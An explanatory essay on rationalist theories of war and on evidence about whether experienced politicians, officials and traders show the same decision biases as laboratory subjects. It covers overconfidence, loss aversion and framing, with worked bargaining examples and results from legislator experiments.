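# Decision biases in experienced political elites, and whether more capable AI agents would escape them

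## What do theories of rational conflict assume about decision makers?

Political elites are people with considerable influence over political decisions, such as legislators, ministers, diplomats, senior officials and military officers. They start wars and sign treaties. Psychologists have spent half a century documenting the systematic errors that people make when they judge and choose, but most of their evidence comes from laboratory subjects: students, online workers and other ordinary volunteers. Whether experienced officials make the same errors matters a good deal for the theory of war, because its most influential version explains how leaders who make no such errors could still end up fighting. (Some writers now carry that version over to machines: Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses it to analyse a conflict between people and AI systems.)

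### The puzzle of costly war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand. This is true even when a leader expects to gain from fighting, because he would gain more by getting the same result without those losses. A theory of war therefore has to explain why the two sides failed to find a deal.

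Some explanations of war say that leaders are irrational, and others say that leaders choose war because soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon set both aside and asked whether war could happen between states that each act as a single, rational decision maker. His answer is the core of the rationalist theory of war, which treats war as a failure of bargaining between actors who pursue their goals rationally.

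Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, each side has an even chance of winning all of it, and each suffers losses worth 10. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to A, so A will accept any settlement that gives it 40 or more. War is also worth 40 to B, so B will concede up to 60. Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 leaves both sides better off than fighting, and this set of settlements is called the bargaining range.

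Let *p* be A's chance of victory, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the costs, so it doesn't depend on *p*. If each side's costs are 0.1 and *p* rises to 0.9, the range moves up to 80–100% of the prize but stays just as wide. A can expect a better deal when it is stronger, but it still has no reason to fight for one.

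The result depends on three assumptions. The sides must be able to divide the prize, or to compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Leaders must be risk-neutral or risk-averse. They must also recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if neither side knows what it is.

The bargaining range can disappear when the sides estimate that probability differently. If A puts its own chance of victory at 0.7, it expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war and demands at least that much. If B puts A's chance at 0.4, B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and concedes at most 50, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate of the same chance by more than the two sides' combined costs, as a share of the prize. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. Mutual optimism isn't always enough for war, because the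 same disagreement would have left a range from 50 to 60 if war had cost each side 20.

### How unbiased leaders can still fight

The leaders in that example need not be foolish. Fearon followed the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Rational leaders can therefore disagree only if each knows something the other doesn't, such as facts about their own country's weapons or its public's willingness to fight a long war. Theorists call this private information.

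Private information alone doesn't explain why rational leaders go to war, though, because both leaders know that their estimates are incomplete and both would gain from sharing what they know. They don't share it honestly because each would also gain from bluffing. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but a bluffing Russia would have said the same thing, and the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its threats believable by doing something a bluffer would be less willing to do, such as mobilising its army, but this raises the risk of the war it hoped to avoid.

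*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) gives a numerical example of the problem. Country A is either strong, and wins a war with probability 3/4, or weak, and wins with probability 1/4. Country B thinks the two equally likely and can't tell which it faces. To be sure of peace, B must offer what a strong A would accept, which is 3/4 of the resources less the cost of war. A weak A will pose as strong and take the same offer. Guaranteed peace therefore leaves B with 1/4 of the resources plus the cost of war, while fighting gives it an average of 1/2 of the resources, less the cost. If war costs each side less than 1/8 of the resources, B does better to fight, even though neither side has made a mistake.

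The other main rationalist cause of war is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one would have a reason to break it later. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and even odds, B can expect 40 if it fights now. If A's chance of victory will rise to 0.8 next year, B can expect at most 30 by waiting, because A could then reopen any agreement and demand at least 70. Both sides would prefer a lasting deal that gives A 55, but nothing can hold A to it.

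Jackson and Morelli add three other explanations for war: prizes that nobody can divide, leaders whose interests differ from their country's, and disputes among many parties in which some coalition can block every agreement. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Perfectly unbiased leaders would still fight wars, though perhaps fewer, because private information and commitment problems don't depend on psychological error.

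The historical record often leaves it unclear which explanation applies. Just before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Together, the two estimates came to far more than 100 percent. Fearon attributes much of the gap to private information, since Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. But he also cites a historian who found that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, so the disagreement fits a psychological explanation as well as a rational one.

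### What counts as a bias

A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of rational belief or choice. An analyst who usually underestimates enemy strength is biased, but one whose estimates scatter randomly and evenly around the truth is inaccurate without being biased. An unusual preference isn't a bias either, because a leader can care enormously about a barren island and still choose consistently.

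The standard of rationality has to be stated because writers use different ones. Jackson and Morelli call an action rational if it maximises the agent's expected payoff given the agent's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. By this standard, a tsar who refuses to compromise because he wrongly thinks he cannot lose is rational. Fearon's stricter standard also requires that the tsar's information justified his belief. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, use the judgment of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer, because they needed a standard they could apply to real crises, where nobody knows the true odds. This is workable, but it leaves a lot to the observer, who usually knows how the crisis ended.

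Four biases recur in research on political decisions. One is overconfidence, which means being surer of one's judgments or prospects than their accuracy warrants. In a study that Kahneman and Renshon cite, people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, although about a third of such businesses succeed. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain.

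Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Most people, for example, refuse a coin toss that would either cost them $100 or win them $200. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. A cabinet might accept a treaty described as keeping 70 per cent of a province but reject the same treaty described as giving up 30 per cent. The sunk-cost effect means continuing a course of action because of what one has already put into it, as when a government sends more troops into a failing campaign so that the soldiers already killed will not have died in vain.

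Psychological research on attitudes to risk conflicts with one of Fearon's assumptions. He thought it safe to assume that leaders don't like gambling on war, and compared one who did to a compulsive gambler, with Hitler as a possible example. Kahneman and Renshon report that people commonly prefer to gamble when they face losses. Given a choice between a sure loss of $900 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000, a large majority take the gamble.

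A willingness to gamble to avoid sure losses can close the bargaining range even when the two sides agree exactly about the odds. Suppose that A and B each regard a whole territory, worth 100, as rightfully their own, so that every outcome feels like a loss. With even odds and costs of 10 for each side, A loses either 10 or 110 by fighting, an average of 60. If A is neutral about risk, it will accept a sure loss of 60 and settle for 40. If A gambles to escape sure losses, it will hold out for more. If both sides hold out for more than 50, they fight. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that a liking for risk is a preference and breaks no rule of rational choice. It departs from the usual rational model when it depends on which outcome a person happens to treat as normal.

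### Do the biases lean towards war?

The psychologist Kahneman and the political scientist Renshon listed known biases and noticed that almost all of them seemed to favour hawkish choices, meaning ones marked by suspicion, hostility and a reluctance to concede. They asked readers to imagine a leader with two advisers, a hawk and a dove. They claim that the usual biases make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

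Overconfidence is the clearest case, since it produces the conflicting estimates that remove the bargaining range. In one wargame experiment, most players overrated their prospects. Those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to do so, though this pattern was statistically significant only among men. Other biases increase suspicion. People tend to attribute an opponent's behaviour to character and neglect the pressures the opponent is under, so they see hostile acts as confirming hostility and friendly ones as forced. They also overestimate how visible their own intentions are. When American-led forces drove towards the Chinese border in the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought that China could not possibly doubt their peaceful intentions towards it, but China sent in almost 800,000 troops.

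Bias also affects how people judge proposals. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when the experimenters attributed it to the Palestinians. Each side also counts its own concessions as losses and the other's as gains, so an equal cut in two arsenals can look unfair to both.

Kahneman and Renshon found "no deep reason" for the pattern and did not claim it held without exception. Most of the experiments behind the biases had nothing to do with conflict, and nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. The tally also depends on which biases are included.

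Some biases could favour peace. Kahneman and Renshon note that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiation as well as battle. In the 1930s, many politicians excused Hitler's conduct as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles when they should have put it down to his aims. Loss aversion can make war more or less likely, depending on what each side thinks it already has. Kahneman and Renshon stress that it makes people resist concessions, but defeat is also a loss. In the earlier example of territory worth 100, if both sides treat an existing 50–50 split as normal, victory leaves a side 40 better off after costs and defeat leaves it 60 worse off. If they also count losses double, war is worth half of 40 minus half of 120, or −40, to each side, the same as giving up 20 of its own 50. Each side would therefore concede up to 20 before it fought, so the range of settlements both prefer to war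 widens from 40–60 to 30–70.

### Are leaders like laboratory subjects?

Using laboratory findings to challenge rationalist theories of war assumes that leaders resemble experimental subjects. William Riker, a founder of the rational-choice school in political science, and Dale Copeland, a scholar of international relations, held that they do not, because training or selection sets leaders apart. If Riker and Copeland are right, students' errors in experiments are weak evidence of how foreign ministers decide, and rationalist theory may describe leaders quite well.

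Kahneman and Renshon's own chapter contains evidence on both sides. They cite financial analysts who, in their own field, were as overconfident as students, and experienced traders of sports memorabilia who showed little loss aversion. *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, 2013) surveyed the wider literature and concluded that experience brings elites closer to the rational actor in several respects, including weaker loss aversion, but may leave them more prone to overconfidence. In the bargaining model, overconfidence alone can eliminate the bargaining range, so a leader could be more rational than a student in most respects and still be more likely to start a war.

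Elites can differ from the public in their opinions, their traits, or their responses to a change in the situation, and a test of the objection needs to distinguish these. Opinions are what people favour, so diplomats may like a treaty more than voters do. Traits are lasting characteristics, such as patience or skill at thinking through an opponent's next move. An experiment measures responses by varying one thing and comparing the answers, and the average change in answers is the treatment effect.

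Suppose researchers tell half of a group of officials that a treaty keeps 70 per cent of a province, and tell the other half that it gives up 30 per cent. Support is 80 per cent with the first wording and 60 per cent with the second. Among ordinary citizens, the same wordings produce 50 and 30 per cent support. The officials' support is 30 points higher, but the wording shifts support by 20 points in both groups, so on this measure they are equally open to framing. The figures could just as easily have shown equal overall support in both groups, with only the citizens swayed by the wording.

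The direct way to find out whether elites respond differently from ordinary people is to run the same randomized experiment on a sample of each, a design known as a paired experiment. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled many such pairs, and Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined his analysis in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. An opinion poll can't do the same job. It might show that generals are readier than voters to use force, but generals may still be as easy as anyone else to sway with a change of wording.

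## Why might experience or selection make leaders less biased, or more?

Officials, unlike students, have spent years doing the job and beat other people to get it. Experience could reduce a bias or strengthen it, and competition for office could favour people with less of the bias or more.

### Six traits that experience might change

Hafner-Burton and colleagues searched psychology and behavioural economics for traits that could plausibly affect political decisions, and found 18. They discuss only the six for which they found some evidence that experienced people differ from novices. For most traits that psychologists study, they found no evidence in either direction, so the six don't show that most biases change with experience.

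Overconfidence is the only one of the six that they expect experience to make worse. Much of the evidence comes from people outside politics. The evidence on loss aversion comes mainly from experiments with market traders, and the results conflict.

Experience should also help people look ahead in games with several rounds, where the best first move depends on what will happen in the last one. In some experiments, about a fifth of players found the best strategy at the first attempt, and about two-thirds found it after playing repeatedly. Practice therefore improved play of the same game, but these results don't show whether a veteran diplomat looks further ahead than a student.

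The evidence is better for anticipating what other players will do. Economists measure this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. A player who ignores the others might pick 50. One who expects the others to pick 50 will choose 33, and one who expects them to choose 33 will choose 22. If everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all choose zero. One study compared students and doctoral economists with a university's trustees and a group of 20 chief executives, company presidents and board chairmen. The subjects with game-theory training got about one step closer to zero, so the result is better evidence about the effect of training than about the effect of seniority.

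Hafner-Burton and her collaborators also had American political and business elites play the game. Hafner-Burton writes in *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* that the sample had more than 100 people, including members of Congress and senior trade negotiators, and took almost two years to recruit through personal contacts. The elites reasoned further than students, mostly because so few of them answered with no strategy at all, but hardly any went beyond two steps.

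Heuristics are rules of thumb that save people from analysing every problem from scratch. Hafner-Burton and colleagues expect experienced people to choose better heuristics and to drop them sooner when they fail. In routine cases, expert clinicians apply a few rules to the data and go straight to a diagnosis. Novices consider many possibilities and work less efficiently, but their patients do no better. In an experiment in China, managers and students played a game modelled on the dealings between firms and central planners. The managers played more strategically throughout, and the gap was widest when the decisions resembled those they made at work. But experts can also overlook details. For example, professional programmers did worse than hobbyists when asked to describe a simple programming task.

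The claim that experience makes people more cooperative rests largely on evidence from Swiss pilots. They played a game in which one person passes money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to send back. Pilots passed more to fellow pilots than students passed to each other, and got a larger share in return. Trust was lower when pilots played with students, so the pilots may simply have trusted members of their own profession. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also concede in a note that cockpit work might make pilots unusually cooperative. The result is therefore weak evidence that experienced American and North Korean negotiators would cooperate with each other.

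The evidence cited for overconfidence comes from American football executives, who overrate and overpay the players they recruit, and from experts in many fields, whose estimates are less precise than they believe. These findings show that experts are overconfident, but not that they are more overconfident than novices, because the studies include no novices. Chess grandmasters did overestimate how many moves they could recall more often than beginners did, but that is narrow evidence for a claim about foreign ministers.

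### What traders learn from markets

People often want more money to give up an object than they would have paid to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect and usually attribute it to loss aversion, since parting with the object feels like a loss. The economist John List tested it in a real market for sports cards by giving traders items at random and letting them swap. If two items are equally popular, about half the people will get the one they like less, so about half should trade. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that 22 to 25 percent of novices traded, compared with 44 percent of experienced traders.

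On that measure, experienced traders come close to the rational benchmark and novices fall well short of it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker loss aversion rather than greater knowledge or skill. But we can't tell from this comparison alone whether trading weakened the bias, because people who never minded parting with their cards may have been the ones who became heavy traders.

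List expected to find the same thing among financial professionals but didn't. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) tested a bias that combines loss aversion with a habit of judging investments over short periods. They recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 undergraduates. In each of nine rounds, subjects received 100 units of money and chose how much to bet. A bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. Half the subjects saw the result after every round, while the other half bet in blocks of three rounds and saw only the combined result.

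The odds were the same in both conditions, so grouping the rounds should matter little to someone who cares only about final earnings. For a loss-averse person it matters a lot. Suppose she gives losses 1.4 times the weight of gains and considers staking 100 units:

- **One round at a time.** She wins 250 with probability 1/3 and loses 100 with probability 2/3. With losses counted at 1.4, the bet is worth 250/3 − 280/3 = −10, so she refuses it.
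- **Three rounds together.** A single win is enough to put her ahead by 50, and she loses overall only if she loses all three rounds, which happens 8 times in 27. The block is worth about +14, so she accepts.

Anyone who weights losses between 1.25 and about 1.56 times as heavily as gains will turn down each bet on its own but accept three of them together.

Students bet an average of 51 units when they saw every result and 62.5 when they saw results in blocks. Traders bet 45 and about 75 in the same conditions. Seeing results in blocks thus raised traders' bets by roughly 30 units and students' by fewer than 12, although the two groups' overall averages were only about three units apart. Haigh and List had quadrupled the stakes for the traders so that the money would matter to them, and the pattern held when traders bet their own winnings from the first part. Some of the "traders" were clerks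 and other floor staff, but Haigh and List found no statistical difference between them and the rest.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that experienced elites are less loss averse, but it found the opposite. Their case on this trait is therefore weaker than it looks.

The result also holds outside laboratory games. In *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016), Larson, List and Metcalfe invited currency professionals to test a new trading platform without telling them that it was also an experiment. Some saw prices every second and others every four hours. The second group invested 33 percent more in the risky fund and made 53 percent higher profits, and the effect persisted among people with many years in the business. Because the experimenters had designed the fund to tend to rise, which accounts for the higher profits, the difference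 in investment is the more interesting result. A study of real trades at the Chicago exchange gives similar evidence. According to CFA Institute's *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005), a digest of that study, traders who were losing bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than had prevailed before.

Market experience can reduce one kind of loss aversion but leave another unchanged, or make it worse. Haigh and List suggest that choices involving risk may draw on different mental processes from choices without it, such as swapping one card for another. Feedback probably matters too, because even quick, frequent feedback reduces a bias only if it shows people their mistake. A card dealer who clings to her stock will see other dealers profit from swaps she refused. A futures trader gets feedback all day, but most of it reflects luck. A losing round doesn't mean the bet was a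 bad one, and in these experiments seeing results constantly makes people too cautious.

### Can anyone learn to be good at crises?

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career studying flawed judgment, while Klein had studied people like fire commanders, who usually consider a single plan, run it through in their minds and act on it successfully. The two expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

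They give two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the person must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. The infants did show early signs, and the nurses soon found out whether they had been right. A stock picker can work just as hard for just as long and gain no such skill, because any public information about a share is already in its price. When Larrick and Feiler reviewed the field in *Expertise in Decision Making*, there was a clear consensus that expertise in decisions emerges only under particular conditions.

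Confidence is no guide to whether those conditions hold, because an intuition that comes from skill feels the same as one that does not. Kahneman and Klein add that people in unpredictable fields sometimes succeed by chance and then think they are skilled. They also describe "fractionated" expertise, in which someone is good at some parts of a job and poor at others without knowing where the boundary lies. An intelligence analyst may know a great deal about a conflict and often see her short-term judgments confirmed. When her long-term judgments are wrong, the evidence is slow to arrive and ambiguous, so her confidence carries over to questions on which she has no skill.

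Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the hopeless category, but they list warfare alongside poker as an environment where the best moves reliably improve one's chances, even though winning is never certain. They don't reconcile these two judgments, but one way to do so is to separate fighting from deciding to fight. An officer can rehearse an ambush dozens of times on exercise and see at once whether it worked. A president may choose between war and peace once or twice in a career, and the consequences take years to appear and are hard to interpret even then. If he threatens an enemy and the enemy backs down, he can't know whether the threat worked or the enemy never meant to attack.

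Leaders can also learn the wrong lesson from crises. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them himself. A leader who suspects a neighbour of hostile plans and masses troops on the border may likewise provoke the hostility he expected. If he did this for twenty years, he would have a lot of experience but still be wrong about what his neighbours had originally intended.

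Some political work offers better conditions for learning. Trade negotiators face similar problems repeatedly, often negotiating with the same people, and they learn within months whether an offer was acceptable. Party whips who predict a vote find out that evening whether they were right. On Kahneman and Klein's account, such people should develop real skill at these tasks. The decision to go to war offers close to the worst conditions for learning, and the rationalist theory depends on leaders getting that decision right.

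Their conditions concern intuition, but government officials can also commission analysis, compare options on paper and argue. Deliberation may catch some errors, but it often starts from an intuitive impression, and experts who know the relevant rules don't always apply them. In 1969 Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked statisticians, including two who had written textbooks on the subject, how many cases various studies would need, and their intuitive answers were wrong.

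### Skill stays close to home

Leaders who have learned to decide well in one job often have to decide in another, as when a governor becomes president or a finance minister moves to defence. The usual evidence that this skill may not carry over comes from two board games. Go and Gomoku use the same board and stones, but in Go players surround territory and in Gomoku they try to get five stones in a row. According to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, a 1975 study by Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev found that world-class Go players beat novices easily at Go but did only slightly better than novices at Gomoku. They say many other studies, in fields from sport to medicine, reached similar conclusions.

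Governing is very different from playing a board game, and a politician's general skills, such as reading people or running a meeting, may transfer better than a Go player's patterns. But the Chinese managers' advantage over students was largest in the tasks closest to their own work, which is consistent with expertise transferring poorly. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also treat experience as specific to a field. When they apply their theory to American dealings with North Korea, they class Colin Powell as a novice in 2002 despite his long military career.

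Narrow transfer also makes experiments harder to interpret. A general who shows the usual framing effect in a question about a fictional epidemic might still be immune to it when planning an operation. That is harder to argue if he shows the effect in a question about troop losses, which is his own subject.

### Does politics pick better decision makers?

Selection for office could make leaders less biased than other people even if they learned nothing from experience. But economists have given reasons to expect selection to favor less able people. Able people earn more outside politics, so they give up more by entering it, and anyone can benefit from good government without taking part in it.

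In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) checked this in Sweden, where the military tested almost all young men for decades. They linked the enlistment records of men born between 1951 and 1980 to lists of everyone who ran for municipal or national office from 1982 to 2010. The tests measured cognitive ability and leadership potential, usually at age 18 or 19. Few of these men can have had political careers by then, so time in office can't explain a high score.

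Politicians scored well above the general population on both measures. Scores were lowest among candidates who failed to win a council seat and rose from councillors to mayors to members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament compared well with people in other elite occupations. They also outscored their brothers, so a privileged family doesn't explain their high scores.

Sweden has strong parties that rank their own candidates, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extending the result to every country. The test scores also cover only men. More importantly, intelligence and leadership potential aren't the same as freedom from bias, although they are related for some errors. In a puzzle Kahneman and Klein discuss, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of students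 at universities like Harvard and MIT got this wrong, compared with about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones. Selection for ability might therefore give a country leaders who make some mistakes less often but don't avoid them entirely.

Politics also selects for traits that no enlistment test measures, probably including confidence. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a one in ten chance of winning a seat, and that running is worthwhile only if the chance is better than one in five. Only those who think their chance is more than twice as good as it is will run, so every winner will be overconfident. This would happen even if voters didn't admire confidence, and the effect would be stronger if they did.

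### When overconfidence beats accuracy

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) built a model in which overconfident people often do better over time than people who see themselves accurately, even though overconfident people make worse decisions.

Two individuals want the same prize, worth *r*, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one does, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one takes the prize. An individual claims the prize when he thinks he is stronger than his rival. If both could see each other's strength perfectly, the weaker would always give way and they would never fight.

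Johnson and Fowler then add two errors. Each individual misjudges his rival's strength by a fixed amount, overestimating it half the time and underestimating it the other half. He may also misjudge his own strength, and an overconfident individual always overestimates it.

Take someone with a strength of 50, in a population of accurate self-assessors, where everyone misjudges rivals by 5 points. If he is accurate about himself, he thinks he is a 50. If he is overconfident by 5 points, he thinks he is a 55. The overconfidence changes what he does against only two kinds of rival:

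- **Slightly weaker rivals.** A rival of 48 looks like either 43 or 53. The accurate individual holds back when he sees 53 and gives up a prize he would have won. The overconfident one claims it every time. This rival makes a claim of his own only half the time, so each extra claim earns *r* − *c*/2 on average.
- **Clearly stronger rivals.** A rival of 57 looks like either 52 or 62. The accurate individual never makes a claim, but the overconfident one does when he sees 52. This rival always makes a claim too, so each extra claim leads to a lost fight and costs *c*.

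If the two kinds of rival are equally common, overconfidence is advantageous when *r* − *c*/2 is greater than *c*, or when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. Johnson and Fowler derive the same threshold for the full model. Above it, a population is stable only if everyone is overconfident by exactly the size of the error they make about others. When the prize is worth between one-third and one and a half times the cost, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can persist, and accurate ones can survive only if errors about rivals are small enough. Below one-third, underconfidence does well.

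Accurate self-assessment does even worse when errors about rivals vary in size, which is more realistic. Overconfidence then does best once the prize is worth about 0.7 times the harm from a fight, and accurate self-assessment is stable only at one exact ratio of prize to harm. If the winner suffers little harm, the threshold falls further. The more uncertain people are about their rivals, the larger the bias that benefits them.

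An individual gains by being overconfident when the others are accurate, but if everyone is overconfident, they all end up worse off. In the example above, suppose the prize is worth 200 and a fight costs each side 100. Two accurate rivals would together average 150 per contest after the cost of fighting, while two overconfident ones would average 100 because they fight more.

The model shows that selection can favour overconfidence, but it has no data on leaders and omits bargaining, the most important element in the rationalist theory of war. Its contestants can't negotiate or divide the prize, as states usually can, so it leaves out the risk that a leader who claims too much will lose a settlement worth having. How much a leader stands to lose through overconfidence is also uncertain. Johnson and Fowler suggest that the bias may have helped people in the past but may no longer do so in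 war, where the potential losses have grown relative to the prize. But ambitious politicians mostly compete with each other for office, where defeat is much less harmful than in war, and they bring the habits that win elections into decisions about war.

Johnson and Fowler, like Hafner-Burton and colleagues, give reasons to expect overconfident leaders, but the two papers differ on the effect of experience. In Johnson and Fowler's model, the useful amount of overconfidence depends on how badly people misjudge their rivals. A diplomat who has dealt with the same adversary for twenty years should misjudge him less, so overconfidence should be less useful to her. Hafner-Burton and colleagues, however, expect her to be more overconfident than a newcomer. A person may keep a bias after it stops being useful, particularly if it helped her get the job.

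The mechanisms make different predictions about which biases should change and in whom:

| Mechanism | Prediction | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from quick feedback that exposes the mistake | Less bias | Officials who repeat similar tasks, such as trade negotiators |
| Frequent feedback that mostly reflects luck | No change, or more bias | Leaders who follow a war through daily gains and losses |
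| Rare decisions with slow or ambiguous results | No change in most biases, more overconfidence | Decisions to start, threaten or end a war |
| Poor transfer between domains | No change outside the familiar task | Leaders who are new to a post or an adversary |
| Selection for ability | Less bias, for errors that able people make less often | New politicians as well as veterans |
| Selection for confidence | More overconfidence | New politicians as well as veterans, most of all where the prize is large and losing is cheap |

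## Do politicians and officials fall for the classic decision errors?

Several teams have given legislators, officers and intelligence agents the tests that psychologists usually give to students. In most of these experiments, the elites made the same errors as everyone else. The evidence is good for framing effects but much weaker for sunk costs, where the best-known result may not show a bias.

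### The Asian disease problem

The standard test of framing is the "Asian disease" problem, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1981. An outbreak threatens to kill 600 people, and the subject must choose between two programmes. Half the subjects read this version:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

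The other half read that 400 people will die under programme A, while programme B offers a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The programmes are the same in both versions, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. In the original experiment, 72 percent chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, but only 22 percent did when they read about deaths.

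Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a cautious person can reasonably choose A and a gambler can reasonably choose B. It is an error to let the way the programmes are described determine the choice. Theories of rational choice require a person to rank the options in the same order however they are presented, a requirement that *In “A League of Their Own?”* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2022) calls invariance.

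Each subject usually sees only one version, so the experiment can't show that any particular person chose inconsistently. But researchers assign the versions at random, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. If 28 percent gamble in one group and 78 percent in the other, at least half of all subjects would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

Some of the switching may be defensible, because someone might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which makes the sure option better in that version than in the other. Politicians and citizens read the same words, though, so this doesn't affect a comparison between them.

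### How legislators answered it

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test of national politicians, reported in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. They interviewed sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel in 2014 and again in 2015, and asked citizens of those countries the same questions in online surveys. They gave the disease problem to 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. On average, the politicians had first won election in 2005 or 2006, so they had about eight years of experience.

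In any survey of politicians, an assistant may have filled in the answers. Two of the researchers explain in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that they avoided this by meeting the politicians in person and handing them a tablet or laptop. Almost everyone who began an interview completed the disease problem.

*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, the study's online supplement, gives the estimated share of each group that chose the gamble:

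| | Politicians: lives saved | Politicians: deaths | Shift | Citizens: lives saved | Citizens: deaths | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 41% | 83% | 42 points | 32% | 74% | 42 points |
| Canada | 34% | 79% | 45 points | 37% | 72% | 35 points |
| Israel | 53% | 69% | 16 points | 39% | 66% | 27 points |
| All three | 41% | 80% | 39 points | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

The wording shifted politicians' answers about as much as it shifted citizens' answers. The smaller shift in Israel means little, because only 29 Israeli politicians took part. The sample of 154 could easily miss a true difference of ten points, so it can't show that the two groups are equally susceptible to framing, but it does rule out the idea that experienced legislators are immune.

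Politicians were also somewhat more willing to gamble overall, at 63 percent compared with 54 percent. This is a difference in risk preference rather than an error. In the raw data, the gap was only 3 to 6 points, depending on the country.

The same pattern appears in local government. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States, and the wording again changed their willingness to take risks. They also reminded some politicians that the decision would be public and could affect their chances at the next election. The reminder made politicians take more risks, but only if they intended to run again.

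A politician who takes more risks under scrutiny may be responding sensibly to what voters reward, so this second result isn't clear evidence of bias. It also may not generalize. When Sheffer and colleagues made some of the legislators in their three countries feel more accountable, the share who chose the gamble in the disease problem fell from 60 percent to 54, which could be chance. The American politicians who planned to run again may also have differed in other ways from those who were leaving.

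### Are politicians less biased than students?

Dutch experiments give the best evidence that politicians might be somewhat more rational than other people. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2016) tested members of the Dutch parliament against the predictions of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they usually avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. It also holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

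Some choices were for real money, and others were hypothetical political decisions. The members of parliament departed from rational choice in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. They were better than students at taking probabilities at face value. In the political scenarios, they seemed to judge gains and losses more by votes than by policy. A policy that moves a country closer to a minister's own goals might therefore still feel like a loss to him if it reduces support for his party.

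Any such sample will be small because the Dutch parliament has only 225 members in its two chambers. Vis and Stolwijk found a similar difference when they compared a larger group, 211 elected councillors from bigger Dutch municipalities, with 260 university students. When the choice was between losses rather than gains, the share who preferred the lottery rose by 17 percentage points among councillors and by 33 points among students.

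This is a weaker test of rationality than the disease problem. Winning money and losing money are different outcomes, whereas saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome. A person who avoids risks with gains and takes them with losses may have unusual preferences, but he hasn't necessarily contradicted himself.

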